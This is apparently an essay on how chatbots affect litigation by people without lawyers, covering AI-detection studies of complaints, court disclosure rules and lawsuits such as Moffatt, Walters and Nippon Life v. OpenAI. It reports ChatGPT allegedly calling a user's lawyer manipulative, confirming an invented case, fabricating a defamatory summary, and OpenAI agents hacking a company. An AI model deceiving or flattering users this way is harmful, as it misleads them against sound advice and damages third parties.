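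*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) estimates how much AI writing reaches the US federal courts. Shah and Levy drew 200 federal civil complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 1.0% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

The 18% covers complaints by both lawyers and self-represented people, although it is sometimes repeated as the share of self-represented litigants who use AI. The sample contains too few complaints by self-represented people, because lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the documents in the archive. The true share among self-represented plaintiffs could well be higher. With only 200 complaints per year, sampling error alone also means that the real figure for 2026 could be anywhere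 between about 13% and 24%.

The detector wrongly flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind Pangram did not use legal text, and that other detectors have wrongly flagged people writing in a second language. The result on the 800 older complaints largely answers the first objection, because those complaints are legal text. It is less reassuring about the second, because a sample dominated by lawyers includes few such writers. The paper also notes that paraphrasing can hide AI text from detectors, which would make the 18% figure too low.

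Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examines 12,842 complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025, all from self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a group of other claims under federal statutes. The study scores each complaint on three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. Some human writing also passes the study's threshold, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share of complaints that passed it before ChatGPT existed. The net share is 13.9% for complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3% for those on court forms. This method estimates how common AI use is across the group but can't show whether any particular plaintiff used it.

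The next table compares flagged and unflagged complaints among those written freely after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff not seen earlier in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court waived the filing fee | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
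| Plaintiff won, among cases that reached a clear judgment | 3 of 47 | 28 of 333 |

At the rate in flagged cases, ten citations fit into fewer than 1,700 words. The additional citations did not bring better results. Flagged cases were dismissed more often, and there are too few wins to say whether AI helped or hurt. People with weaker claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, so the gap in dismissals doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. Neither study compares the same claim with and without AI help.

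Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, before and after AI became common. Dismissals went from about 60% to 63%, settlements from 20% to 23%, and losses from 19% to 13%. Wins stayed below 1%. The mix has barely changed, but the volume has roughly doubled, so settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If some of the people who settled came to court because of AI, they benefited in a way that the stable success rate doesn't show.

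Courts have more work as a result. Self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year before 2023 and reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025. By mid-2025 each one averaged 23.3 docket entries (the filings, orders and other events that a court records) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Total docket entries in these cases rose 158% per court. Cases with lawyers on both sides also had 23% more entries each. Cases still take about as long to finish as they did before the pandemic.

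Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, and the Georgetown critique offers other causes, such as household debt and the retreat of federal agencies from consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025. Those could explain part of the rise, but not why AI-like text went from almost nothing to 18% of complaints over the same years.

Justice Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice told Mach that self-represented litigants now file documents that look as they should, but understand their cases no better than before. He also finds it harder to talk them out of bad arguments, and suspects that chatbots have been agreeing with them.

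### The case against certification, and the reply

Grossman, Grimm and Brown argue that certification orders duplicate existing law. Anyone who cites cases from a chatbot without checking them has already failed to make the inquiry Rule 11 requires, and if Rule 11's penalties don't deter that person, another form is unlikely to. They also object that the orders are often unclear about whether a grammar checker or an AI-assisted search engine counts. They fear that litigants will avoid useful tools to stay out of trouble.

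Judges who favour the orders mostly agree that the underlying duty is old. In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Christopher Benjamin, a county judge in Miami-Dade, describes the January order as reinforcing longstanding principles. That makes it hard to see what the certificate adds for lawyers, but it could be the first notice to a tenant who has never heard of Rule 11 that she is promising anything about her citations when she signs. It works as a notice only if it is on the form she signs, because if she has to find the order on a website first, she is likely to miss both the warning and the requirement.

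The orders do more than duplicate Rule 11, however. They add requirements that a party can breach even when her filing is accurate, and this hurts lay users most. Under Judge Starr's order, the judge could strike filings with flawless citations because they lacked a certificate, and in Miami-Dade failure to disclose was itself a breach. People without lawyers are the most likely to miss a local requirement. The Supreme Court of Florida removed this risk by tying the promise to the signature that everyone already has to give.

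Grossman, Grimm and Brown see "no problem" with making self-represented litigants disclose AI help, even though lay users might resent it. They note that some jurisdictions already require disclosure when a lawyer drafts papers behind the scenes. That comparison is weaker than it was in 2023, because a litigant knows when a lawyer has helped her but, as Paquette found, may not know that a tool was AI. *Mandatory AI Disclosures* argues for one uniform disclosure rule to replace the many local ones. Uniform wording would deal with the confusion caused by differences between courts, but it would not help litigants who don't know they have used AI.

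The objection about tools is that litigants don't have equal access to them. Slaw's *The Inevitability of AI in Court* (2025) observes that law firms can buy more accurate AI applications that individuals can't get. A tenant without a lawyer therefore starts with a less reliable draft and has poorer means of correcting it. This is a good reason not to make her certify legal analysis, but it doesn't excuse citing an invented case, any more than limited access to databases would.

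No one knows whether certification deters people from suing. Self-represented filings kept rising as the orders spread after 2023, but those totals don't count people who gave up a good claim to a deposit after reading the word "contempt". That fear would do the most harm to cautious people, since reckless litigants would sign anyway.

The reply to the access-to-justice objection comes mainly from those who have to answer the filings. In *Brownfield*, a public school district asked for $7,000 for time spent on a motion with false citations, and the judge awarded $500. If the request was accurate, the district paid the other $6,500. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* (2026), Lee Barrett, a lawyer at a mortgage company, writes that defendants who receive polished filings have to pay someone to check whether the cases exist and support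 the claim. Courts have more work too. Hinkley told Mach that reading a self-represented litigant's brief "used to be one job" and "now it's two".

Three defence lawyers writing on the blog Product Law Perspective go further, calling different rules for different parties "a subsidy for AI-enabled abuse". Their example is Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in 2024 and then tried to reopen it with ChatGPT's help. Nippon says it spent nearly $300,000 responding, which works out to roughly $5,000 for each of about 60 filings. It has since sued OpenAI.

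The example supports their complaint about cost better than it supports certification. Some of her filings cited invented cases, but many were motions in a case that was already over. If she had checked and certified every citation, Nippon would still have had to answer all 60. Courts have other ways to limit the number of filings. In Quebec, a person whom a court has declared a vexatious litigant needs the chief justice's permission to sue. Even this creates work for the court, since Paquette told Mach that the applications for permission have also become longer and more sophisticated.

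Despite these lawyers' complaints, courts usually hold lawyers and self-represented litigants to the same rules, at least for citations. Florida's rule binds both groups, as did the two circuits' orders, and where other courts have been lenient, it has mostly been about penalties. Barrett wants defendants to ask for an AI order at the start of every self-represented case, with disclosure in each filing. If the company's lawyers had no matching duty, the rules would favor the company. The Georgetown critique points out that debt collectors use AI to file lawsuits in bulk, many of which they win because nobody responds. An invented or outdated authority in one of those lawsuits is dangerous because there is no trained person on the other side to catch it.

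Defenders of lay litigants can fairly point out that, in the table above, a landlord's lawyer needs ten minutes to look up ten cases while the tenant needs half an hour. But landlords can answer that they didn't choose the citations, and that they may be a retired couple with one flat and no lawyer. For invented cases, the landlord has the better argument, as long as someone makes the lookup quick and obvious. But requiring the tenant to certify what a real case means achieves very little, because the opponent will read the case anyway.

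### Making the check cheaper

Free databases would be more useful to litigants if the filing form linked to them. Litigants could still miss a case's later history, but a court could reduce that risk by paying for public access to a service that flags overruled cases.

A citation checker on the court's filing website would do the first step for her. It would search for each citation in her document and show her any it could not find before she submitted it. The same list could go to the opponent and the judge, so that they would not have to repeat the search. Liu and colleagues' test with planted errors suggests that such a tool would reliably catch invented cases but be less reliable on details such as page numbers. The tool should ask her to recheck the citations it could not find rather than reject the document, because its database may not include some unpublished decisions.

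A national checker seems worth its cost even if only self-represented federal plaintiffs and defendants used it. Suppose, hypothetically, that it cost $2 million a year. That is about $48 for each of the 41,490 self-represented cases in fiscal 2025. The checker would pay for itself if, in one of every 145 cases, it saved one side the $7,000 that the school district requested in *Brownfield*.

Warnings take even less effort. Grossman, Grimm and Brown proposed public notices on court websites as an alternative to certificates, and the Supreme Court of Florida expressly left its courts free to educate and warn people. Thomson Reuters' *Guiding self-represented litigants* describes courts trying to help people use AI responsibly without seeming to endorse it. The National Self-Represented Litigants Project has run webinars on invented cases, how to write prompts, and why law from another province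 may not apply. Mach gives no figures on whether attendees made fewer mistakes. Warnings have had mixed results in individual cases. Mr Rafique and Mr Kimmel both repeated the error after a judge had warned them. A warning on the signature page, before the first mistake, might work better than one from a judge afterwards, but that needs testing. A court could show it to half its filers for six months and compare how many untraceable citations each half submits.

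Giving people a chance to correct a filing has a longer record. An opponent who seeks sanctions under Rule 11 must first send the request to the filer, who then has 21 days to withdraw or fix the document. This protection doesn't apply when the judge raises the problem herself. Florida's new rule gives the signer notice and a hearing but no right to correct the filing. Barrett reports that one of Florida's appeal courts has both ordered remedial steps in a self-represented case and asked the filer to explain himself. A short, automatic period for correcting a first mistake would suit people like Mr Gunnarsson, who removed his three invented cases the day HMRC found them. It would have done little for Mr Kotchka, who continued after his sister's lawyers had told him about the problem.

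A litigant can use that period only if someone tells her about the error. In National Magazine's *AI blindness in the courtroom*, a Canadian judge asks what a lawyer owes an unrepresented opponent whom an AI tool has plainly misled, and leaves the answer to the profession. Lawyers in an adversarial system don't have to make the other side's case, but telling a tenant "we can't find this decision" hardly does that, and the lawyer has to search for the decision anyway. The duty could stop there, without requiring him to tell her which real case would have helped.

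Courts could enforce such a duty through costs awards. A lawyer who discovers an invented case and writes to the tenant the next day could recover the cost of the search if she refuses to withdraw the citation. If he waits to raise it at a hearing two months later, he should recover nothing for work that a letter could have prevented.

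## When a reader may rely on a chatbot's answer

When someone acts on a chatbot's wrong answer and then sues the company behind it, the court asks whether she was entitled to believe the answer, and her training can affect the result. Unless contract terms made her responsible for checking, she usually had no duty to check the answer, unlike someone who signs a court filing, who has to check it.

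### An airline chatbot and a bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Mr Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two one-way tickets, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, but a representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

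Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. He treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on to their cost. The customer had to prove that:

- the airline owed a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
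- the customer reasonably relied on it
- that reliance caused a loss

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. Finally, it argued that Mr Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

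He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Mr Moffatt paid and what the tickets would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

Opening the link would have taken almost no effort and might have saved $650, so the check was worth making under the cost formula used earlier. Rivers asked whether the customer had any reason to make it. A customer who opened the page would have had two contradictory statements from the same company and nothing to show which was right. But she could then have phoned the airline, and Mr Moffatt did speak to an Air Canada representative that day about the size of the discount. Another court might have reduced the damages slightly for that missed chance.

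Rivers's reasoning is most persuasive when a company is describing its own rules. Air Canada sets its fare policy and can correct the chatbot once for every customer. If the letting agency put a chatbot on its website, a customer could likewise rely on it for the agency's fees, but she would have a little more reason to check the law on deposits elsewhere, because the agency doesn't make that law. *Moffatt* carries little weight as precedent. In a message to other lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

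### Reasonable and justifiable reliance

Reasonable reliance, the standard in *Moffatt*, depends on whether an ordinary careful person would have relied on the answer, much like the reasonable person test in negligence law. Justifiable reliance depends on what this particular reader knew and could be expected to notice.

In *Field v. Mans* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court had to choose between reasonable and justifiable reliance. Mr and Mrs Field had sold land to a company controlled by Philip Mans, and they could demand the unpaid price if the company transferred the land without their consent. The day after the company secretly transferred it, Mans wrote asking them to waive that right and didn't mention the transfer. When he later went bankrupt, the lower courts let him discharge the debt because a prudent seller would have checked who owned the land. The Supreme Court held that this standard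 was too demanding. Congress had borrowed its terms from the common law of fraud, and 36 of the 46 states with a rule on the point required something like justifiable reliance. Five required reasonable reliance, and five required only that the victim had in fact relied.

The Supreme Court took its examples from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A buyer may trust a seller who falsely says that his land has no mortgage, even if the records office is across the street. A buyer who looks at a one-eyed horse cannot recover from a seller who called it sound. An experienced horseman also cannot recover for a defect he would recognise at first glance, but a novice can, because the defect may not be obvious to him.

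Neither the horseman nor the other buyer has a duty to investigate the horse. The horseman's training matters only because he would notice more in the same glance. If buyers had a duty to check that grew with expertise, he would also have to look for defects that take effort to find.

Suppose a chatbot cites a House of Lords judgment from 2015. An English lawyer should notice the error immediately, because the House of Lords stopped hearing appeals in 2009, but a tenant would not. If the chatbot invents a case with a plausible court and date, neither of them would spot it at a glance. But justifiable reliance also requires a person to investigate once she has discovered something that should warn her, and a lawyer who has read about invented citations has arguably had that warning.

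*Field* concerned fraud, however, and courts have little sympathy for a liar who complains that his victim was too trusting. A company whose chatbot makes a mistake usually hasn't lied, so a careless reader has a weaker claim to the same leniency. *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (Gergen, 2018) describes how, even in fraud cases, American courts came to treat justifiable reliance as reasonable reliance, and so dismissed most claims against lower-ranked law schools over misleading employment statistics.

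### A journalist who doubted the answer

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff was the man ChatGPT had accused, and the reader of its answer lost nothing. That reader, Frederick Riehl, was a journalist researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. He already had a copy of the complaint, the document that sets out the claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document, and it replied that it could not read the link. After repeated requests, it produced a summary anyway, saying that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, whom it called the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement. Walters was a radio host, and the lawsuit contained no such accusation.

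Riehl found within 90 minutes that the summary was false. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called it "obviously erroneous information", and the error was obvious to someone who had the real complaint.

Defamation law protects reputation, so a claimant doesn't have to show that a reader relied on the statement. But under Georgia law, Walters had to show that a reader could reasonably take the statement as describing actual facts about him. In the extracts from her ruling in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Judge Tracie Cason considered "a reasonable user like Riehl". Such a user knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", had seen repeated disclaimers, and would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. Riehl didn't believe it either. Judge Cason applied an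 objective test, but gave the reasonable reader Riehl's experience.

Judge Cason also found no negligence. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts to prevent such errors as industry-leading. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent things was careless. She answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however much care it took, which is strict liability. As a public figure, Walters in any case had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. Goldman points out that judging OpenAI by industry practice is a problem because a company of its size more or less sets that practice.

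Walters also admitted that the answer had done him no harm. Each of these findings was enough on its own to defeat his claim, so the ruling gives only weak support to the view that a disclaimer alone protects a developer.

### A travel agent and a credulous stranger

Suppose a travel agent had asked Air Canada's chatbot the same question before flying to her grandmother's funeral. If she knew that the airline refused late applications, she would not have believed the answer or relied on it, so she would lose under either standard.

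If she knew only that other airlines refused them, her training would not count under a strict ordinary-person test, and she would win as Mr Moffatt did. Under justifiable reliance, a court could say that the answer should have made her suspicious. But she would still have a decent claim, because airlines set their own policies and Air Canada's website is a sensible place to look up Air Canada's. Her claim would be much weaker if she had handled Air Canada's bereavement bookings for years and had forgotten the rule. None of these outcomes depends on a separate duty to open the link.

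Suppose the manager of a small radio station, who has never used ChatGPT, takes Riehl's place. He asks about the same lawsuit, sees the same warnings, believes the summary and cancels Walters's show. The finding that Walters suffered no harm would no longer hold. Walters could also dispute the finding that the answer did not convey facts, since the manager has neither the complaint nor Riehl's experience. But the finding on negligence would not change, because OpenAI took the same care whoever was reading. Walters would probably still lose. A private person, who would need to prove only negligence, might win with better evidence.

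OpenAI would call the manager's belief unreasonable. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Radio Host's Libel Lawsuit*, it made that argument about Riehl early in the case, claiming a "near universal consensus" that responsible users fact-check AI output. People may agree in principle, but only a quarter of respondents in Kelley and colleagues' survey described comparing an answer with another source.

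The customer and the station manager also differ in whom their credulity harms. A customer who trusts a chatbot too readily loses her own money, which is some reason to hold her carelessness against her. When the station manager trusts it too readily, Walters loses his show, and he had no chance to check anything. That is a reason to take the manager's belief seriously. But no single reader's belief should settle the matter, because a developer would then be liable for whatever its most gullible user took literally. A court could instead ask what typical users of the service believe, including those without Riehl's knowledge.

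If Riehl had published the accusation, Walters would have had a better defendant to sue. The American think tank AEI (2025) argues that a newspaper that repeats a chatbot's false claim is more exposed to liability than the chatbot's maker, and that this is good policy. It is clearly good policy when the reporter has the real complaint and can check the claim against it.

### How much a disclaimer should count

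A notice that AI can make mistakes was more useful to Riehl than to the station manager. Riehl could compare the summary with the complaint, but the manager would have to know that complaints are public, find the right one and understand it. The notice should therefore count for less against the manager. ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link should count about equally against both men, because it concerned that very summary and anyone can see why it matters.

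*Moffatt* mentions no disclaimer. A general disclaimer would have made little difference, since it would not have told the customer whether to trust the chatbot or the linked page. If the chatbot had said that the linked page prevailed in any conflict, the tribunal would have had much less reason to excuse the customer from opening it. A traveller and a travel agent could follow that instruction equally well. But Air Canada could then leave a known error uncorrected and rely on customers to catch it, so a court should still ask why the airline hadn't fixed the chatbot.

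The case against general disclaimers is that everybody knows most sources are fallible. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy observes that people know newspapers make mistakes, but newspapers are still liable for libel. The reply in the same exchange is that nobody who has tried ChatGPT could think its output accurate. That described the early ChatGPT that Riehl used better than it describes current systems, which are right far more often. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the assumption behind the ruling to become harder to defend as people trust AI more. She also thinks an English court could reject a claim like Walters's without discussing disclaimers, because English law requires serious harm to reputation and the only reader did not believe the statement.

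### Rulings since *Walters*

A court in Munich took a very different view on 28 May 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. One summary had falsely connected the plaintiffs with other companies. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, who reported the ruling for the German broadcaster DW, the judges rejected this argument because the summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* adds that the judges held Google responsible partly because only Google can change the algorithm and correct the summaries. PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be* explains that they judged the summary from an average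 user's point of view.

Neither the Munich court nor Rivers would require readers to follow links, and doing so would have helped the Munich readers less. Mr Moffatt's link led to the correct rule. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that none of Google's linked sources contained the connections its AI had drawn, so a reader would have had to infer from their absence that the summary was wrong. The contrast with *Walters* is partly factual, since Riehl had seen several warnings. The Munich court also ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, whereas Walters sought money. Google said it would appeal.

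Google has tried to extend the reasoning in *Walters* from an experienced journalist to the general public. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that in January the company told a federal judge in Illinois that, because AI Overviews carry disclaimers, ordinary users would not take them as fact.

A Delaware court let another defamation case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, go ahead without deciding that point (Adams, 2026). The activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 false statements by Google's AI, including invented accusations of sexual assault. He says one person told him they believed an AI-generated claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Google pointed to its disclaimer, but Starbuck's complaint didn't mention it, and Google accepted for the purposes of the motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory. The ruling does not clearly depart from *Walters*, which also survived a motion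 to dismiss (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). Walters lost only after both sides had gathered evidence.

Starbuck may have better evidence of fault than Walters, who never asked OpenAI for a correction. Starbuck says he first complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and that its legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025, before the statements he is suing over. If those letters identified particular false claims, Google knew something about the claims that its users did not know and would not have learned from a general disclaimer.

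## Lawsuits against OpenAI over legal and medical advice to lay users

Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern advice that users followed, whereas Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck sued over what a chatbot told other people about them. An insurer blames ChatGPT for helping a woman reopen a case she had settled, and a Florida pastor blames it for his delay in getting medical treatment. Neither user had a lawyer or doctor reviewing the chatbot's answers. No decision in either case has been reported, and most of the details below are one side's allegations.

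### A settled claim, reopened with ChatGPT

Graciela Dela Torre claimed disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 under her employer's group policy. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, paid her for a little over two years and then stopped, so she sued. They settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

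According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on 4 March, a woman who had signed a release in her case changed her mind a year later. In January 2025, her lawyer reminded her of the release and told her that nobody could reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that he was trying to manipulate her emotionally. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. In the motion, she argued that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms.

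On 13 February 2025, the judge refused to undo the settlement, ruling that it was valid and that the plaintiff's "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen it. By then she had started another lawsuit against two other companies. In March she added Nippon to it and, according to Nippon, repeated the claims she had already given up.

Nippon lists 31 documents from the first case, including the motion to reopen it, and 57 from the second (one of them appears on two lists). Nippon says ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of them. The total of 88 is well above the 60 or so used earlier, and lowers Nippon's average cost from about $5,000 per document to about $3,400. In one document, she asked the judge to make Nippon's lawyer prove he had been injured in an accident, although the judge had already given him extra time because of it.

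Nippon's complaint identifies only one invented decision, supposedly from a federal court in South Carolina. The citation leads to an unrelated case about overtime pay. When Nippon asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with the decision, it answered yes and summarised it. A lay user who tried to check the citation by asking the chatbot again would have been wrongly reassured.

### When the chatbot checks the lawyer

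Unlike the tenant in the earlier example, Ms Dela Torre already had an expert's answer to her question. Her lawyer had told her that the case was over, and the judge later agreed with him. If Nippon's account is right, she should have asked her lawyer to check the chatbot's output instead of using it to check his advice.

An untrained person will find it hard to choose between a lawyer and a chatbot that disagree. Lawyers make mistakes too, so a chatbot that always agreed with the lawyer would also do harm. ChatGPT would have done better to suggest a second opinion from another lawyer, which is a check a lay user could actually make. OpenAI could build that response into ChatGPT once for every user. Calling the user's lawyer manipulative instead gives her a reason to distrust the one person who had read the settlement and understood it.

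Her own responsibility grew after the judge's ruling. All 57 documents in the second case, about two-thirds of the total, came after it. Like Mr Rafique after his warning, she no longer had to choose between competing opinions, because a court had told her the answer. ChatGPT is therefore easier to blame for the first motion than for the second lawsuit.

### What Nippon claims and how OpenAI responds

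Nippon makes three claims:

- interference with a contract, because ChatGPT allegedly induced Ms Dela Torre to break the settlement
- abuse of process, because it allegedly helped her use court procedures to harass the company
- the unlicensed practice of law

The plaintiff is seeking $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

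OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI said Ms Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. It said she was responsible for the arguments she made, and that the judge in her case could decide whether they were appropriate. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

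In its reply, Nippon argues that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool, that OpenAI showed its intentions through how it trained ChatGPT, and that OpenAI knew about Ms Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon considers inconsistent with calling ChatGPT a system that merely predicts words. OpenAI answers that persistence doesn't show that a system desired a result. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

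The argument about intent matters because the interference claim requires OpenAI to have known about the settlement and deliberately induced the woman to break it. Nippon's evidence that OpenAI knew seems weak, because automatic monitoring is very different from an employee reading about the settlement. If logging a conversation were enough, OpenAI would count as knowing everything its users typed. What ChatGPT "desired" has no bearing on who could have prevented the loss most easily.

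Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by saying that ChatGPT doesn't practise law while telling the court that it advances access to justice. Both claims can be true, since a law library helps people without lawyers and doesn't practise law. But ChatGPT, unlike a book, can respond to a letter from a user's own lawyer by telling her that he is manipulating her. The comparison with a library becomes weaker as ChatGPT tailors its answer more closely to one person's dispute.

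### Licensing law as a rule about expertise

Licensing law would shift responsibility from the developer to the user as the user's expertise grows. If a lawyer has ChatGPT draft a motion, she reviews and signs it under her own licence. Nippon says that OpenAI has practised law without a licence if ChatGPT gives the same draft to Ms Dela Torre, who is not a lawyer.

There is good reason to treat lay people differently, because they can't easily tell a bad legal adviser from a good one. The state checks the adviser for them through licensing. Kalish quotes *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 Illinois decision that described the licensing statute as protecting litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders".

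However, Nippon brought this lawsuit and wants the court to stop ChatGPT from helping its opponent, Ms Dela Torre, who is the person such a law is supposed to protect. Kalish adds that Nippon relied on a statute written for unlicensed individuals and left out a 1917 Illinois statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, which looks like a better fit. In Kalish's view, a friend who had given Ms Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law.

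A ban would also block useful answers. It would prevent a chatbot from inventing a case for the tenant, but also from explaining an eviction notice to her. If she couldn't afford a lawyer, she would have to manage alone. A rule that made the developer pay for certain avoidable errors would let her keep using the chatbot.

### ChatGPT as a defective product

*Designed to Cross*, a Stanford Law School post by a writer who has worked on legal software since 2011, recommends treating the case as a question of product design. Under a common American test, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by choosing a reasonable alternative. As an alternative, the post suggests a system that would refuse to give conclusions about a particular person's legal position, whatever the user said to persuade it. The system would also disclose what it did not know about the court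 and the stage of the user's case, and an outside body would vet it before release.

One advantage of this approach is that it focuses on controls that affect every user, so a court need not examine each wrong answer separately. Another is that it limits the value of disclaimers, because a manufacturer can't excuse an unreasonably dangerous design by telling customers not to rely on it. According to the post, no court had yet applied product law to a generative AI system in this way.

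But an alternative design that refuses to draw conclusions about a user's own case would remove much of what makes a chatbot useful to lay people. A tenant who asks whether her landlord has missed the deadline for returning her deposit wants such a conclusion. Refusing these questions would prevent wrong answers, but it would also prevent all the right ones. A court applying the design test should count that loss against the alternative design. Narrower changes look easier to justify, such as checking citations against court records, or telling users to consult another lawyer when theirs disagrees with the chatbot.

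Product liability law is also a poor fit for Nippon's loss, because it mainly covers injuries and property damage. In *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), the Supreme Court of Illinois generally barred product claims for purely financial loss, with narrow exceptions. Nippon's legal fees are a purely financial loss. Someone physically injured by a chatbot's advice would not face this obstacle.

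A design claim could also help plaintiffs avoid Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for content that other people provide. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes how a plaintiff can challenge the design of a service instead of its content, and compares *Nippon* with two cases in which juries found against Meta in March 2026 over harm to children. OpenAI might struggle to use Section 230 anyway, since ChatGPT's answers are arguably OpenAI's own content.

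### A pastor who delayed treatment

In *Winters v. OpenAI*, a Florida pastor has sued in California state court over medical advice. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he says ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says it led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

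Even if OpenAI was careless, the plaintiff would have to show that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor sooner and that earlier treatment would have prevented at least some of the injury. The chat records should show what ChatGPT told him. It may be harder to prove what he would have done without it, because people also put off seeing a doctor for other reasons.

Under the cost formula used earlier, someone in his position should get a professional check. Suppose a doctor's appointment costs $300 and one reassuring answer in 200 misses a serious illness. If the doctor would catch 80% of these mistakes, and each one caught early avoids a loss of $500,000, the appointment prevents an expected loss of $2,000. These figures are invented, but the appointment would still be worth its cost if the chatbot missed a serious illness only once in 1,300 answers. When the stakes are this high, a lay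 user should often pay an expert to check the answers of even a very reliable system.

But the patient has to know that he might be in danger, and a chatbot that tells him to wait takes away his reason to check. A general instruction to consult a doctor does little to help if the conversation has persuaded him that he need not hurry. A doctor who asked about her own symptoms might recognise the warning signs despite the answer. The pastor had no medical training, which is a good reason to expect the developer to do more.

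A chatbot that refused to discuss symptoms would protect the pastor, but it would also stop correctly sending other people to hospital. A safer design would keep answering questions but tell the user plainly when to seek urgent care. If the pastor can show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT often failed to give this warning, and could have fixed it at a reasonable cost, he has a strong argument that OpenAI should bear most of the loss.

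State governments have also sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Eight more states sued in October. "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, as well as allegations about delusions, suicide and violence. A state can seek changes to a service for everyone, so it may be able to address a recurring error without asking how careful each patient was.

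### Different victims

The pastor says he himself was injured by following ChatGPT's advice. He could have protected himself by seeing a doctor, and California reduces a claimant's damages in proportion to his own fault. His lack of medical training should matter when a jury decides how much care to expect of him.

Nippon received only the court papers that followed ChatGPT's advice, not the advice itself, and it had to read and answer them. It could not have avoided the cost by being more careful with AI. The letting agency's customer in the earlier example was in a similar position, although Nippon has far more money and its own lawyers.

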